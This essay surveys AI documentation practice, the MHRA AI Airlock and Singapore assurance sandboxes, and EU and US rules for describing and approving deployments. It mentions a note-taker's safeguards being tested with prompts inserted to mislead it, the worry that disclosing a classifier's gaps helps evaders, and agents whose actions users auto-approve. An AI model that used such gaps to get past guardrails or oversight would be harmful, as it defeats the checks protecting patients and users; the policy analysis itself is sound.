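Mamirov and colleagues want the documentation for every high-impact model to have the same 20 to 30 essential fields, in a format that software can read, so that reviewers could compare models without searching through 97 headings. They also built an automated system that finds public documentation and scores it out of 100. Intended use is worth only 10 points (5 for the main uses, 2 for the users and 3 for out-of-scope uses), so a developer could leave it out and still score 90. The scoring table has no entry for an agent's tools or permissions.

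Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that developers would keep updating after release. Each safety hazard would get a public identifier, as software security flaws already do. A company building on a system could look up a hazard and check whether its version included the fix. This would suit deployers better than a fuller model card, because it covers the whole system and would be updated as the system changes.

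Chae and colleagues designed a "safety card" for models that anyone can download. The developer would disclose which other models influenced the released model, for example by producing its training data, and how the released model learned its safety behaviour. The developer would also describe how the model behaved in tests of realistic misuse, instead of giving a general warning.

Chae and colleagues also want developers to write their use policies into the licences themselves. In their sample, 61.4% of the models had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights without restricting how people use the model. A separate use policy can conflict with such a licence, and they think the licence often takes precedence. Including the policy in the licence would make its exclusions easier to enforce in court, but developers would still have little way of knowing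 what people do with a model on their own computers.

### Cost, secrecy and length

Mamirov and colleagues say developers neglect good documentation partly because it takes staff and requires cooperation between teams that normally work separately. Their system scored 50 models for less than $3 in total, but that covered only finding and rating what developers had already written. Tests for deception or cyberattacks cost far more. Cost and effort are weaker reasons to omit the deployment fields, which are often the ones missing. The developer of a sentiment classifier, for example, could write in a few minutes that nobody has tested it on medical notes.

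Developers also worry about revealing training methods, data sources and design choices to competitors, but most of these are not deployment details. Customers can often see who may use a product and what it can do, so publishing this information would reveal little. A company might have better reasons to keep its internal use of a model secret, since competitors could learn from it how the company does its research.

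Security is a stronger reason to withhold some information. A precise account of what a classifier fails to catch would help people who want to get past it. Anthropic publishes its Risk Report with redactions, so the public sees less of the argument than a reviewer with confidential access. The hazard identifiers that Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose avoid part of the problem because they are meant for flaws that developers have already fixed, though companies that had not yet installed the fix would still be exposed.

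Even careful readers may not finish a long card. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 ran to 319 pages. The reviewer, who regularly writes about such cards, skipped parts of this one.

Chae and colleagues discuss consumer-law research finding that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, though they also advise against overloading the template. The LessWrong review suggests that length is a problem even for expert readers.

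A developer could state on the card's first page who can use each version, which safeguards were on in each test, and which model answers when a safeguard triggers. The Fable 5.1 card already contains most of this information, but the explanation of the fallback to Opus 4.8 is on page 46.

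## What does a regulatory sandbox add to a written description?

Descriptions, safety cases and system cards set out how people are supposed to use a system. A regulatory sandbox can test whether that account is accurate. The best-documented example for AI is the AI Airlock, which the MHRA has run since 2024 for AI medical devices. Its tests revealed things about products that their purpose statements could not have shown. The tests did not settle where the legal boundaries lie, and the MHRA has not measured whether the Airlock makes products safer.

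### From application to exit report

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with some analysis continuing into May. The MHRA followed five steps:

1. **Application.** Developers had three weeks in June and July 2025 to apply and name the regulatory problem they wanted to explore. The MHRA received 51 applications, interviewed a shortlist and chose seven.
2. **Agreed question.** From October, each firm and the MHRA worked through what the product does and which rules apply to it, and narrowed the problem to something they could test.
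3. **Test plan.** They wrote the plans together, mostly in November and December.
4. **Supervised testing.** Three firms tested their products on data for about five months. All seven took part in workshops with clinicians, regulators, patient representatives and AI specialists in February 2026.
5. **Exit report.** Each firm wrote up its own results, and the MHRA drew its conclusions in a separate report.

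Supervision in the Airlock is lighter than the name suggests. The firms ran the tests and analysed the results themselves. The "real-world testing" is not a clinical investigation, and the product's output does not affect anyone's care.

Firms largely define their product before any test begins. TORTUS, which makes software that writes clinical notes, first planned to vary eight things, including the type of consultation, its length and the template for the note. Its real-world test varied only one of the eight, whether the clinician had typed in extra information, while also switching two safeguards on and off. TORTUS dropped the templates because customers use hundreds of them and each would have needed its own large sample. Narrowing the test made the question answerable in five months, but nobody knows whether the safeguards work equally well with every template.

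### The pilot

The first round of the Airlock was smaller. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 developers applied, five got a place and four finished, because the fifth went into administration. Applicants most often mentioned the problem of whether their product counted as a medical device. Three of the four firms wanted to explore this, but the MHRA left it for later because time was short and other regulators were planning to look at it.

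AutoMedica tested a tool that answers clinicians' questions by looking up the answers in official guidelines. The tool produced no hallucinations (invented statements) on 436 questions, while a baseline model produced 23. This result shows with 95% confidence that the tool's hallucination rate is below about 0.7%, so it could still invent something as often as once in 150 answers.

Philips generated 4,000 synthetic radiology reports with a language model and had a language model judge their quality. The MHRA worried that such a judge might repeat the errors of the model it was judging. OncoFlow worked on how to explain an AI system's suggestions to cancer specialists.

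The fourth firm, Newton's Tree, monitored a radiology product at two hospitals and found that clinicians at one were relying on it too much. Fatigue, time pressure and inexperience contributed. A deployment description would probably have listed clinician review of the output at both hospitals.

### TORTUS: when does a note become advice?

TORTUS transcribes a recorded consultation, and a language model then drafts the clinical note or referral letter. The clinician has to review the draft before it goes into the patient's record. TORTUS sells the product as a documentation tool, which puts it in Class I, the lowest risk class, where firms certify their own devices. If the product also supported diagnosis or treatment, it might belong in Class IIa, where an outside body would have to assess it.

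A language model can add things nobody said. One draft stated that a patient had "no known chemical or asbestos exposure at work", which nothing in the consultation supported. A doctor who believed it might overlook a lung disease caused by the patient's job.

In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), TORTUS calls this "scope drift" and explains how it measured it. Software splits each note into chunks and checks them against the transcript. A second language model then assesses whether each unsupported chunk could lead to a new or different diagnosis, change a prescription, or affect a clinical decision in some other way. If the model answers yes on any of these for even one chunk, the whole note counts as drifting.

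The firm used this measure to test two safeguards. The "Shell" compares the draft with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The "Context Guardrail" screens anything the clinician types into a text box and is meant to block instructions such as a request for a diagnosis.

For the virtual test, TORTUS used simulated consultations, each with an added prompt designed to mislead the system. For the real-world test, it reran real consultations in the background, without changing the notes that clinicians received. The table gives the share of notes with drift.

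| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail clearly helped in the simulations but had no statistically significant effect in real use, probably because clinicians rarely try to manipulate the system. Only 15% of the real consultations had anything in the text box. With simulated data alone, TORTUS would have overestimated the guardrail's effect in ordinary use, though the guardrail may still be worth having against deliberate misuse. A reviewer could have learned from the product's purpose statement that licensed professionals use it, but not how they use the text box.

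The result also depends heavily on what one counts. With both safeguards on, 20% of real notes drifted, but only 1.3% of the chunks in an average note did. Both figures can be right, because a note has many chunks. If a note had 17 chunks, each with an independent 1.3% chance of drift, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.987^17 ≈ 20%

A reviewer who saw only the 1.3% could easily think the problem was negligible.

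The exact percentages warrant caution. An AI judge decided what counted as drift, and the MHRA concluded from another of the seven cases that AI judges are not sufficient on their own. The breakdown by type is also inconsistent. In the simulations with both safeguards on, 12% of notes are listed as having drift in the "other" category, but only 10% as having any drift. The measure also covers only what the model adds, so leaving out an allergy would not count as drift.

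A more basic objection is that an invented sentence is a mistake and does not give the product a new purpose. The MHRA report's introduction to the case treats hallucinations as safety risks for the firm to control, whereas a feature designed to support clinical decisions may change the product's intended purpose and risk class. On that view, a note-taker that drifts in 39% of its notes performs badly but remains a Class I device.

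TORTUS argues that intended purpose alone may not be enough to classify products like its own, since the notes can influence a doctor whatever the firm intended. But it does not propose a drift rate at which a product should move to a higher class, and the workshop participants did not agree on a boundary either. The MHRA's distinction seems right for legal classification, because otherwise any sufficiently unreliable product would change class. It is of little help to the safety reviewer, who needs to know the drift rate in both cases.

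### Numan: when does wellness advice become medical?

Numan sells a weight-loss programme that combines medication with coaching. Its app includes Nu, a chatbot that gives general advice on food, exercise and habits. Numan regards Nu as a wellness product rather than a medical device, but was considering features that might make it one, such as explaining a user's blood test results.

The firm took four versions of Nu, some of them hypothetical, to a workshop on 5 February 2026 and asked participants how each should count.

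| Version | Information Nu would use | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clinical or structured personal data | Fairly easy to justify as wellness |
| 2 | Lifestyle data, such as sleep, diet and weight | Personal advice did not settle the matter by itself |
| 3 | Blood tests that a clinician has reviewed | Much harder to justify as wellness |
| 4 | Blood tests plus a memory of past conversations | Might amount to medical monitoring |

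Much of the discussion was about iron. Telling a user that their iron is low may only be passing on information, but telling them they have an iron deficiency sounds more like a diagnosis. Recommending supplements or tracking the user's iron over several months also makes the output more medical. The advice could also be wrong if Nu has no information about an illness that changes what is normal for that person. The patient representative still argued strongly for letting Nu use more context, because it would make the answers more useful.

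In the general session, participants treated wording and disclaimers as meaningful signs of whether a product was medical. When they discussed particular versions of Nu, they paid more attention to what it would do, and they found example outputs more useful than carefully chosen words. A reviewer reading a deployment description may therefore learn more from ten sample answers than from another paragraph on the product's purpose.

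MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* also shows how much the setting matters. Participants saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice, but thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They also thought that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, while "You may have this disease" would not. This second distinction looks easy to exploit, because a developer could add "may" to every answer and many worried users would still act the same way.

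The workshop found no precise threshold between wellness and medicine. Technical problems prevented a live demonstration of the prototype, so participants discussed a product they had not seen working. They also ran out of time to discuss Aegis, a safety classifier that checks Nu's messages after they are sent. Numan had wanted to know whether using Aegis to control the conversation in real time would affect the product's legal status.

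Numan did learn which planned feature to raise with the regulator before building it. Participants also suggested that firms whose products are close to the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a medical device and what stops it from gradually becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce such a statement because it has no authority over products that are not medical devices.

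### The other five cases and the recommendations

The remaining firms had less trouble saying what their product was for. They struggled more to say what counts as good performance or a significant change.

- DeepX Health makes a tool for assessing possible skin cancers. It asked whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming the results. The model would stay the same, but the risk would not.
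- Eye2Gene helps identify genetic eye diseases. These are so rare, and genetic tests so often inconclusive, that it is hard to set a reliable threshold for raising an alarm.
- NHS England's Safe Summarisation drafts hospital discharge summaries. Its team worked out which tests a new prompt or a new underlying model would have to pass.
- Panakeia's PANProfiler looks for certain genetic features of bowel cancer in images of tissue. In 791 cases it had a sensitivity of 97.9% and a specificity of 93.8%. The firm then improved the software and could not find clear guidance on whether the new version needed a new assessment.
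- Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. Agreement with pathologists may therefore be the wrong standard for it.

The MHRA drew 31 recommendations from the seven cases, addressed to itself, to manufacturers and to the bodies that assess devices. Under those that concern descriptions, manufacturers should show what a product does through example outputs and typical user journeys. They should also review the combined effect of new features, because individually harmless features can add up to a medical function. The MHRA itself should consider publishing each device's purpose statement alongside its registration. Currently, nobody verifies the purpose statement of a Class I device when the device enters the market, so a firm like TORTUS decides for itself whether its description fits.

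These recommendations are not yet binding. Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second phase, found that participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it. They most consistently asked the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clear guidance.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore tried something similar in 2025 across ten industries. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the government agency IMDA, brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications. The pilot's aim was to learn about testing, and no regulator advised on how the law applied, so it was not strictly a sandbox.

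Each organisation first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were a priority in 15 of the 17 cases. Breaches of application-specific rules and harmful or offensive content were each a priority in nine. Other choices depended on the use. A firm that screens job candidates worried about bias, and one with a chatbot for Malaysian public services worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

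The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks because these can't test whether a chatbot answers correctly from one company's internal documents. Benchmarks can test for abusive text, since most products have similar standards for that. Ten cases therefore used simulations of unusual situations, and nine used test data made for the particular application. Finding or making suitable data was a problem in 13 of the 17.

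The organisations also found it hard to define a good answer. For example, a "faithful" summary can mean that the source supports every statement, or only that nothing contradicts the source. The invented sentence about asbestos in the TORTUS case would fail the first test but could pass the second. Standard scores can also give every fact equal weight. A summary of a colonoscopy report might be useless because it gets the number of polyps wrong, even if nearly everything else is right, and only someone with medical knowledge would know to check that number first.

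An application at Changi General Hospital summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. The testing firm Softserve checked its intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Softserve compared the facts the model extracted with the correct ones, then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what the recommendation should have been. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline. A tester can do this only if the description shows the intermediate steps.

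Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Even if 300 independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate could still be 1%. For a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, it takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. In a guest article in the pilot's report, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts that number at about 10,000, which gives only a 63% chance.

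The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their report cannot show how many of the applications were reliable or whether testing improved them. It is more useful as a record of what organisations have to decide before they can start testing.

### European supervision and American waivers

The EU's AI Act gives sandboxes a legal role that the Airlock lacks. Under Article 57, the authority supervises testing under an agreed plan and gives the provider an exit report on the activities and results. The provider can use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the bodies that assess the product must take the report into account. Authorities cannot fine a provider under the Act for breaches during the test if the provider follows the plan and their guidance in good faith, but the provider remains liable for any damage it causes.

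The Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, moved this deadline to 2 August 2027. The Council gave the changes final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The Commission has also drafted rules for the sandboxes. Small firms and start-ups would take part for free, while authorities could recover their costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 December 2025.

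In December 2026, the member states agreed on a broader recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of products. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that, under the recommendation, governments should set clear conditions for taking part, including who is liable and how a product will reach the market afterwards. Governments should also have procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm, and should collect and analyse the results.

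The recommendation is not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, the proposal was meant for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. It therefore probably changes little for sandboxes under the AI Act.

American proposals rely more on waiving rules than European ones do, although the new EU recommendation also allows temporary exemptions. Under the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, an AI company could ask the government to waive or modify federal regulations for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets firms test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences they would otherwise need.

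A waiver makes the written description more important. In an AI Act sandbox, one of the Act's ordinary requirements may still cover a hazard that the provider forgot to mention. If the government has waived the relevant rule, the company's application may be the only place anyone would have looked for the hazard. An agency that grants waivers should therefore ask for at least as much detail as one that only supervises.

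### How good is the evidence that sandboxes work?

The University of Nottingham evaluated the Airlock pilot through 29 interview sessions with 25 people, along with observation and surveys. According to the MHRA's summary of the findings, firms reported a better understanding of the regulations and more systematic ways of testing. They also said the short schedule had limited how deeply they could explore their problem.

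It is hard to tell how much of this improvement the sandbox caused. The MHRA accepted about one applicant in eight in the pilot and one in seven in the second phase, and in the pilot it favoured firms that were ready to test. The Nottingham evaluation found that those firms had already thought carefully about their regulatory problem. One participant called the work "something we need to do anyway". The Airlock may mainly have brought that work forward, which is useful, but a before-and-after comparison would then overstate the benefit.

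Neither evaluation compared the firms with similar ones outside the sandbox. If the MHRA has more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and then count the questions reviewers ask about each firm's later submissions. One round would include too few firms to be enough. Suppose all seven firms in the sandbox later got through review without a question about their product's purpose, and only three of seven firms outside it did. Even if the sandbox had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

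Failures are also less visible than successes. The MHRA deserves credit for publishing the TORTUS results, including the finding that one safeguard made no difference in practice. But the firms wrote their own case studies, and Singapore's organisers never saw the test results. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree, so a firm can keep a bad result private.

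Financial regulators have run sandboxes for longer, and there is better evidence on what those achieve. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2016. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, relative to firms that did not enter, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They attribute this partly to investors having better information about the firms and partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty.

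The effect on information could plausibly carry over to AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy TORTUS now knows that the Shell cuts drift by roughly half, which it could not have learned from the purpose statement. The funding result is not evidence of safety, since investors may also fund a product that harms people. The Financial Conduct Authority lets firms test on real customers, while the Airlock keeps a product's output away from decisions about patients. That protects the patients, but it also means testers in the Airlock cannot observe what happens when a doctor acts on a wrong note.

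## Can a general-purpose model be described precisely enough?

TORTUS could test its product because the software has one job, writing clinical notes. But developers offer general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to millions of people for open-ended work, so any list of the assistants' uses will be incomplete.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, explain why generality troubles safety engineers. When engineers build a system for a specific purpose, such as logistics, they can identify its hazards, estimate their severity and work out how dependable the system has to be. This is much harder for a generic language model with a few prompts and perhaps the ability to press buttons on a screen, because people use it for almost any task done at a computer. For many of these tasks, it is not easy to specify a correct result in advance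 or to check for one afterwards.

The trial counts from earlier assume that the tester can recognise a failure, which does not always hold. A tester can check whether a delivery route includes every address, but two testers may disagree about whether a letter to a landlord is tactful. It is often easier to specify what must not happen. For example, a tester can check the rule "The agent must not send the letter before the user has read it" without defining a good letter.

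A reviewer who can't get a complete list of uses has four main options.

| Approach | Who does most of the work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's capabilities, whatever the setting | The developer, once per model | Ordinary mistakes, and people trusting the model too much |
| Describe access and permissions, and leave purposes open | The developer, or whoever connects the tools | Harm from advice, which needs no tools |
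| Approve only named applications | The developer and the regulator, once per application | Forbidden uses that look like approved ones |
| Make each business describe its own use | The business | People who use the model directly |

### What people actually do with assistants

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper from September 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort a sample of consumer messages by topic. At the time, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent around 18 billion messages a week. Only 4.2% of the messages were about programming. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, so a description that was accurate at the start of that year would have been quite inaccurate by the end.

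Small categories can still involve a lot of people. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, which is about 340 million a week. A developer who listed only uses above 2% would have left them out.

Anthropic has compared declared and actual use more directly. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (June 2025), the company wrote that it had not designed Claude for emotional support. It then found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations, roughly 131,000, involved emotional or personal uses such as counselling or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

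Both studies use AI to classify the conversations, so the percentages are approximate. The conversations come from consumer accounts, and usage through other companies' products may be quite different.

A developer can estimate how much a list of uses leaves out. The method, which statisticians call Good–Turing estimation, is to sort a random sample of conversations into types and count the types that appear exactly once:

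chance that the next conversation is of a new type ≈ types seen once / conversations in the sample

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 conversations by type and finds 300 types that appear only once (these numbers are invented). About 3% of future conversations will then be of a type not on the developer's list. For a service with 100 million conversations a week, that is about 3 million a week.

The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the conversations, and it can't show whether the missing uses are dangerous. In the earlier three-context example, 1% of the uses caused 91% of the harm, so a list that covers 97% of conversations could still miss most of the risk.

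### Testing capabilities whatever the setting

A developer doesn't need to know who will use a model to test whether it could help someone break into a network. The developer runs the test once per model, and the result is relevant to every customer. The testers have to give the model good tools and switch off its safeguards, because a weak test would understate what a determined user could achieve.

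Bloomfield and Rushby think that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy "typically provides little credible assurance", and they want regulation to target the deployed system and its application. But they also acknowledge that some harms come from a system's capabilities rather than its failures. An assistant that finds a software vulnerability for a criminal is doing what the user asked. The criminal chooses the setting and will not describe it to a reviewer, so a capability test is probably more useful for this kind of harm than a description of the application.

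An argument from inability is much less useful for ordinary mistakes. A model that is too weak to design a pathogen can still misread a lease or give someone the wrong dose of a medicine. Buhl and colleagues note that such arguments do not yet deal well with malfunctions, or with broader risks to society that have little to do with any one dangerous capability. They also see an open question about dangerous capabilities that defenders could also use to reduce harm.

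Once a model passes the danger threshold, as Astra did, the test shows that someone must control access, but not which customers should have it. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for supporting the other kinds of safety argument were far less developed.

### Describing access and leaving purposes open

Buhl and colleagues do not think a safety case has to be about one particular use. They treat who can access a frontier model, and how, as key elements of the context. A reviewer could therefore ask for a full account of access and permissions while accepting that the model's purposes will stay open.

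The refund agent shows why this can work. Its $150,000 limit holds whatever customers ask for, even if they try to cheat the shop, because every refund goes through the same payment software. So the reviewer does not have to predict customers' requests.

But the limit works only because the money has to pass through a tool, and advice doesn't. A chatbot without tools would have an empty list of permissions but could still give dangerous medical advice. In the ChatGPT study, 5.7% of messages, or about a billion a week, were about health, fitness, beauty or self-care.

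Permissions can be vague too. An agent operating a browser logged in to the user's bank, email and several shops can do nearly everything those sites allow, so "can use a web browser" is about as informative as "helps with everyday tasks". The reviewer needs to know which sites the agent can reach and which actions require confirmation.

Users may also change the permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user to approve actions such as editing a file. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. "A person approves each action" would accurately describe the default settings but would be wrong for a large minority of sessions.

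Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Some experienced users had probably stopped approving every action and started interrupting when something looked wrong. A reviewer would want to know which kind of supervision the safety argument relies on, because someone who interrupts late can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

The same study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions would take about 80 irreversible ones. Irreversible actions are a sensible place to start the description, and the developer can list the tools that make them possible without knowing each user's purpose.

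### Approving only named applications

Buhl and colleagues say it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario of a general-purpose system individually. They think developers may have to narrow their safety cases to specific applications, or risk assessment and safeguards may improve enough to keep the cases broad. They prefer a broad scope where developers can assure safety, because developers and society both benefit when people can use a system for more things.

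Narrowing the scope restores the specific purpose that Bloomfield and Rushby's hazard analysis requires, but each application then needs its own trials. At the 1 in 1,000 level, 200 applications would take 599,000 trials. The developer would have to run most of them, and a regulator would have to read 200 submissions.

Somebody also has to enforce the list of approved applications. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests to an assistant are for approved applications, and the other five are disguised requests for something else. If the assistant did no better than the Mistral model in the off-topic tests by Lei and colleagues, it would wrongly refuse about 26 of the 95 and answer about one of the five. A dedicated filter might do better, but most of the burden would still fall on people with legitimate requests.

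Approving only named applications barely works for models that anyone can download. Chae and colleagues point out that the Open Source Definition, which common open-source licences must meet, forbids restrictions on fields of use. A developer who wants such a limit therefore has to write a different licence. Only 17.8% of the models in their sample had a custom licence that included a use policy.

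Anthropic already combines named approval with open-ended use by limiting Mythos to vetted organisations and letting anyone use Fable. So the two futures that Buhl and colleagues described can coexist. Named approval seems worth the effort for a few dangerous abilities, where there are few legitimate users and a mistake could do great harm. Requiring it for everyday tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, would waste everyone's time.

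### Asking each business to describe its own use

A business that builds on a general-purpose model knows things the developer can't know. Of the eleven fields in a deployment description, the developer could fill in the model version, part of the access route and some of the safeguards. The online shop would have to supply almost everything else, including what the agent may refund and who reads its conversations.

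The shop also needs information from the developer. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to give businesses access to the evidence behind their safety claims and a way to connect outside checks to the model. Without these, a business can describe its own refund rules precisely and still not know how often the model ignores instructions. If thousands of businesses each had to test for that, they would repeat much of the same work, and the smaller ones would probably skip the tests.

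The biggest gap is that many people use the model directly, not through another business's product. The 700 million weekly users in the ChatGPT study, for example, were using OpenAI's own consumer product. Only OpenAI could describe that deployment, and it can't list all the uses.

Some misuse is also spread across several businesses. A criminal could ask one company's coding assistant for one part of an attack and another company's assistant for the next. Each request might fit the description the company gave its reviewer. The model's developer is better placed to notice the pattern if all the requests run through its servers, although privacy agreements may limit what it can look at.

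When users download a model, the developer does not see their requests and may not be able to enforce its use policy. According to Chae and colleagues, US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had proper notice of them.

### Intended purpose in EU law

The EU's AI Act combines capability assessment with duties on businesses that use a model. For AI systems, much depends on the intended purpose. Software sold for ranking job applicants falls within a high-risk category, while a holiday-planning product built on the same model normally does not.

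The Act gives providers of general-purpose models separate duties that do not depend on a single purpose. The provider must document the model and give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), regardless of who will use it.

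The two sets of rules overlap when a business puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Suppose a recruitment agency sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose, which can make the agency the legal provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply. The agency knows how it uses the rankings, so it makes sense to give it some of the responsibility. But a small agency whose staff have started pasting CVs into a chatbot may not realise that it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose.

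The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate and hand over information, but it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This rewards an exclusion that takes no effort to write, and the agency must then document a system it knows little about.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers use more realistically. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, the provider of a model with systemic risk gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the provider expects them to use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It must also describe the model's different versions and how their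 safeguards and risks differ, which would separate Fable from Mythos.

Expected use is a better basis for review than intended purpose. Anthropic did not design Claude for emotional support, but it has counted those conversations and so has reason to expect them. The Code also requires the provider to explain why the risks are acceptable and to name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A reviewer could compare those conditions with new usage data.

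The Model Report focuses on systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control, so bad advice about a lease would probably not appear in it. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the provider releases the model.

### What would the American bills approve?

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills.

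| Bill | Who does the checking | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

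Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence for a model. Such a licence is simple to administer, but if the government approved the model behind Fable and Mythos because of Fable's classifiers, it would still have to decide whether Anthropic could offer the model without those classifiers.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to approving deployments, because evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), co-sponsor Celeste Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems "go into wide use". But a system can come into wide use gradually. A company might start with 200 of its own engineers, move on to 1,000 outside testers, and then open the system to everyone. The law would need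 to specify which of these steps requires a new test.

The draft also has two provisions that do not need a list of uses. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, including unforeseen ones. The government could require companies to keep a set level of human oversight as they develop frontier models, which would directly restrict one of the company's own deployments. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

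The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, focused on developers. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo an annual audit, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The newsletter Policy Gradients adds that only the very largest developers would have outside verifiers judge whether their safety practices were adequate. At the others, auditors would check only whether the company followed its chosen framework. A company could therefore pass without anyone outside it having approved a particular model or deployment.

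ARI, an advocacy group, objected that this left developers to weigh for themselves the harms and benefits of releasing a high-risk model. The government could step in if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but by then the model might already be in use. The government's orders could also cover a company's internal use, as the forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes.

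The July bill also required a public report whenever a developer deployed a "new or substantially modified" frontier model. Read literally, that requirement might not apply if a developer switched off classifiers like Fable's for a group of customers, because the model itself would not have been modified. Those customers would still gain abilities that the safeguards had blocked.

An approval could avoid this by naming the model version, who may access it, the tools it can use and the safeguards that must stay on, while leaving most purposes open. A change to any of these would need a new decision. Fable, Mythos and the planned version for biologists would each need a separate approval.

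## Do reviewers find more risks when a system is described in detail?

A detailed description of a deployment takes more work to write and read than a one-line summary. That work is worthwhile only if it helps reviewers notice risks they would otherwise miss, and the evidence so far is mixed. A good description helps people answer questions about what is in it, but people are surprisingly bad at noticing what it leaves out. A British aircraft disaster also shows how a thick safety file can reassure people who have not read it.

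### What a diagram did for 24 students

The most direct test comes from software security. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) gave 24 master's students in Hamburg two similar applications to analyse, one a week. Each application consisted of several small services that exchange data. The students always had the source code and a short text description. For one application they also had a data-flow diagram, with labels for features such as encryption and links from its items to the code that showed they existed. Half the students had the diagram in the first week and half in the second, so neither practice nor a difference between the applications can easily explain the result.

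The students answered six questions, worth nine points in total. They averaged 6.75 points with the diagram and 4.79 without it. If the diagram had made no difference, a gap that large would turn up about once in 400 experiments. The students took about the same time either way, roughly 35 minutes.

Nearly half of the gain came from one question, which asked the students to list the services that a particular service connects to. The diagram let them follow arrows instead of having to recognise several kinds of connection in Java code, and their average score on the question doubled. The diagram made almost no difference when the students had to find the service that handles authorisation, probably because that service was named "auth_server".

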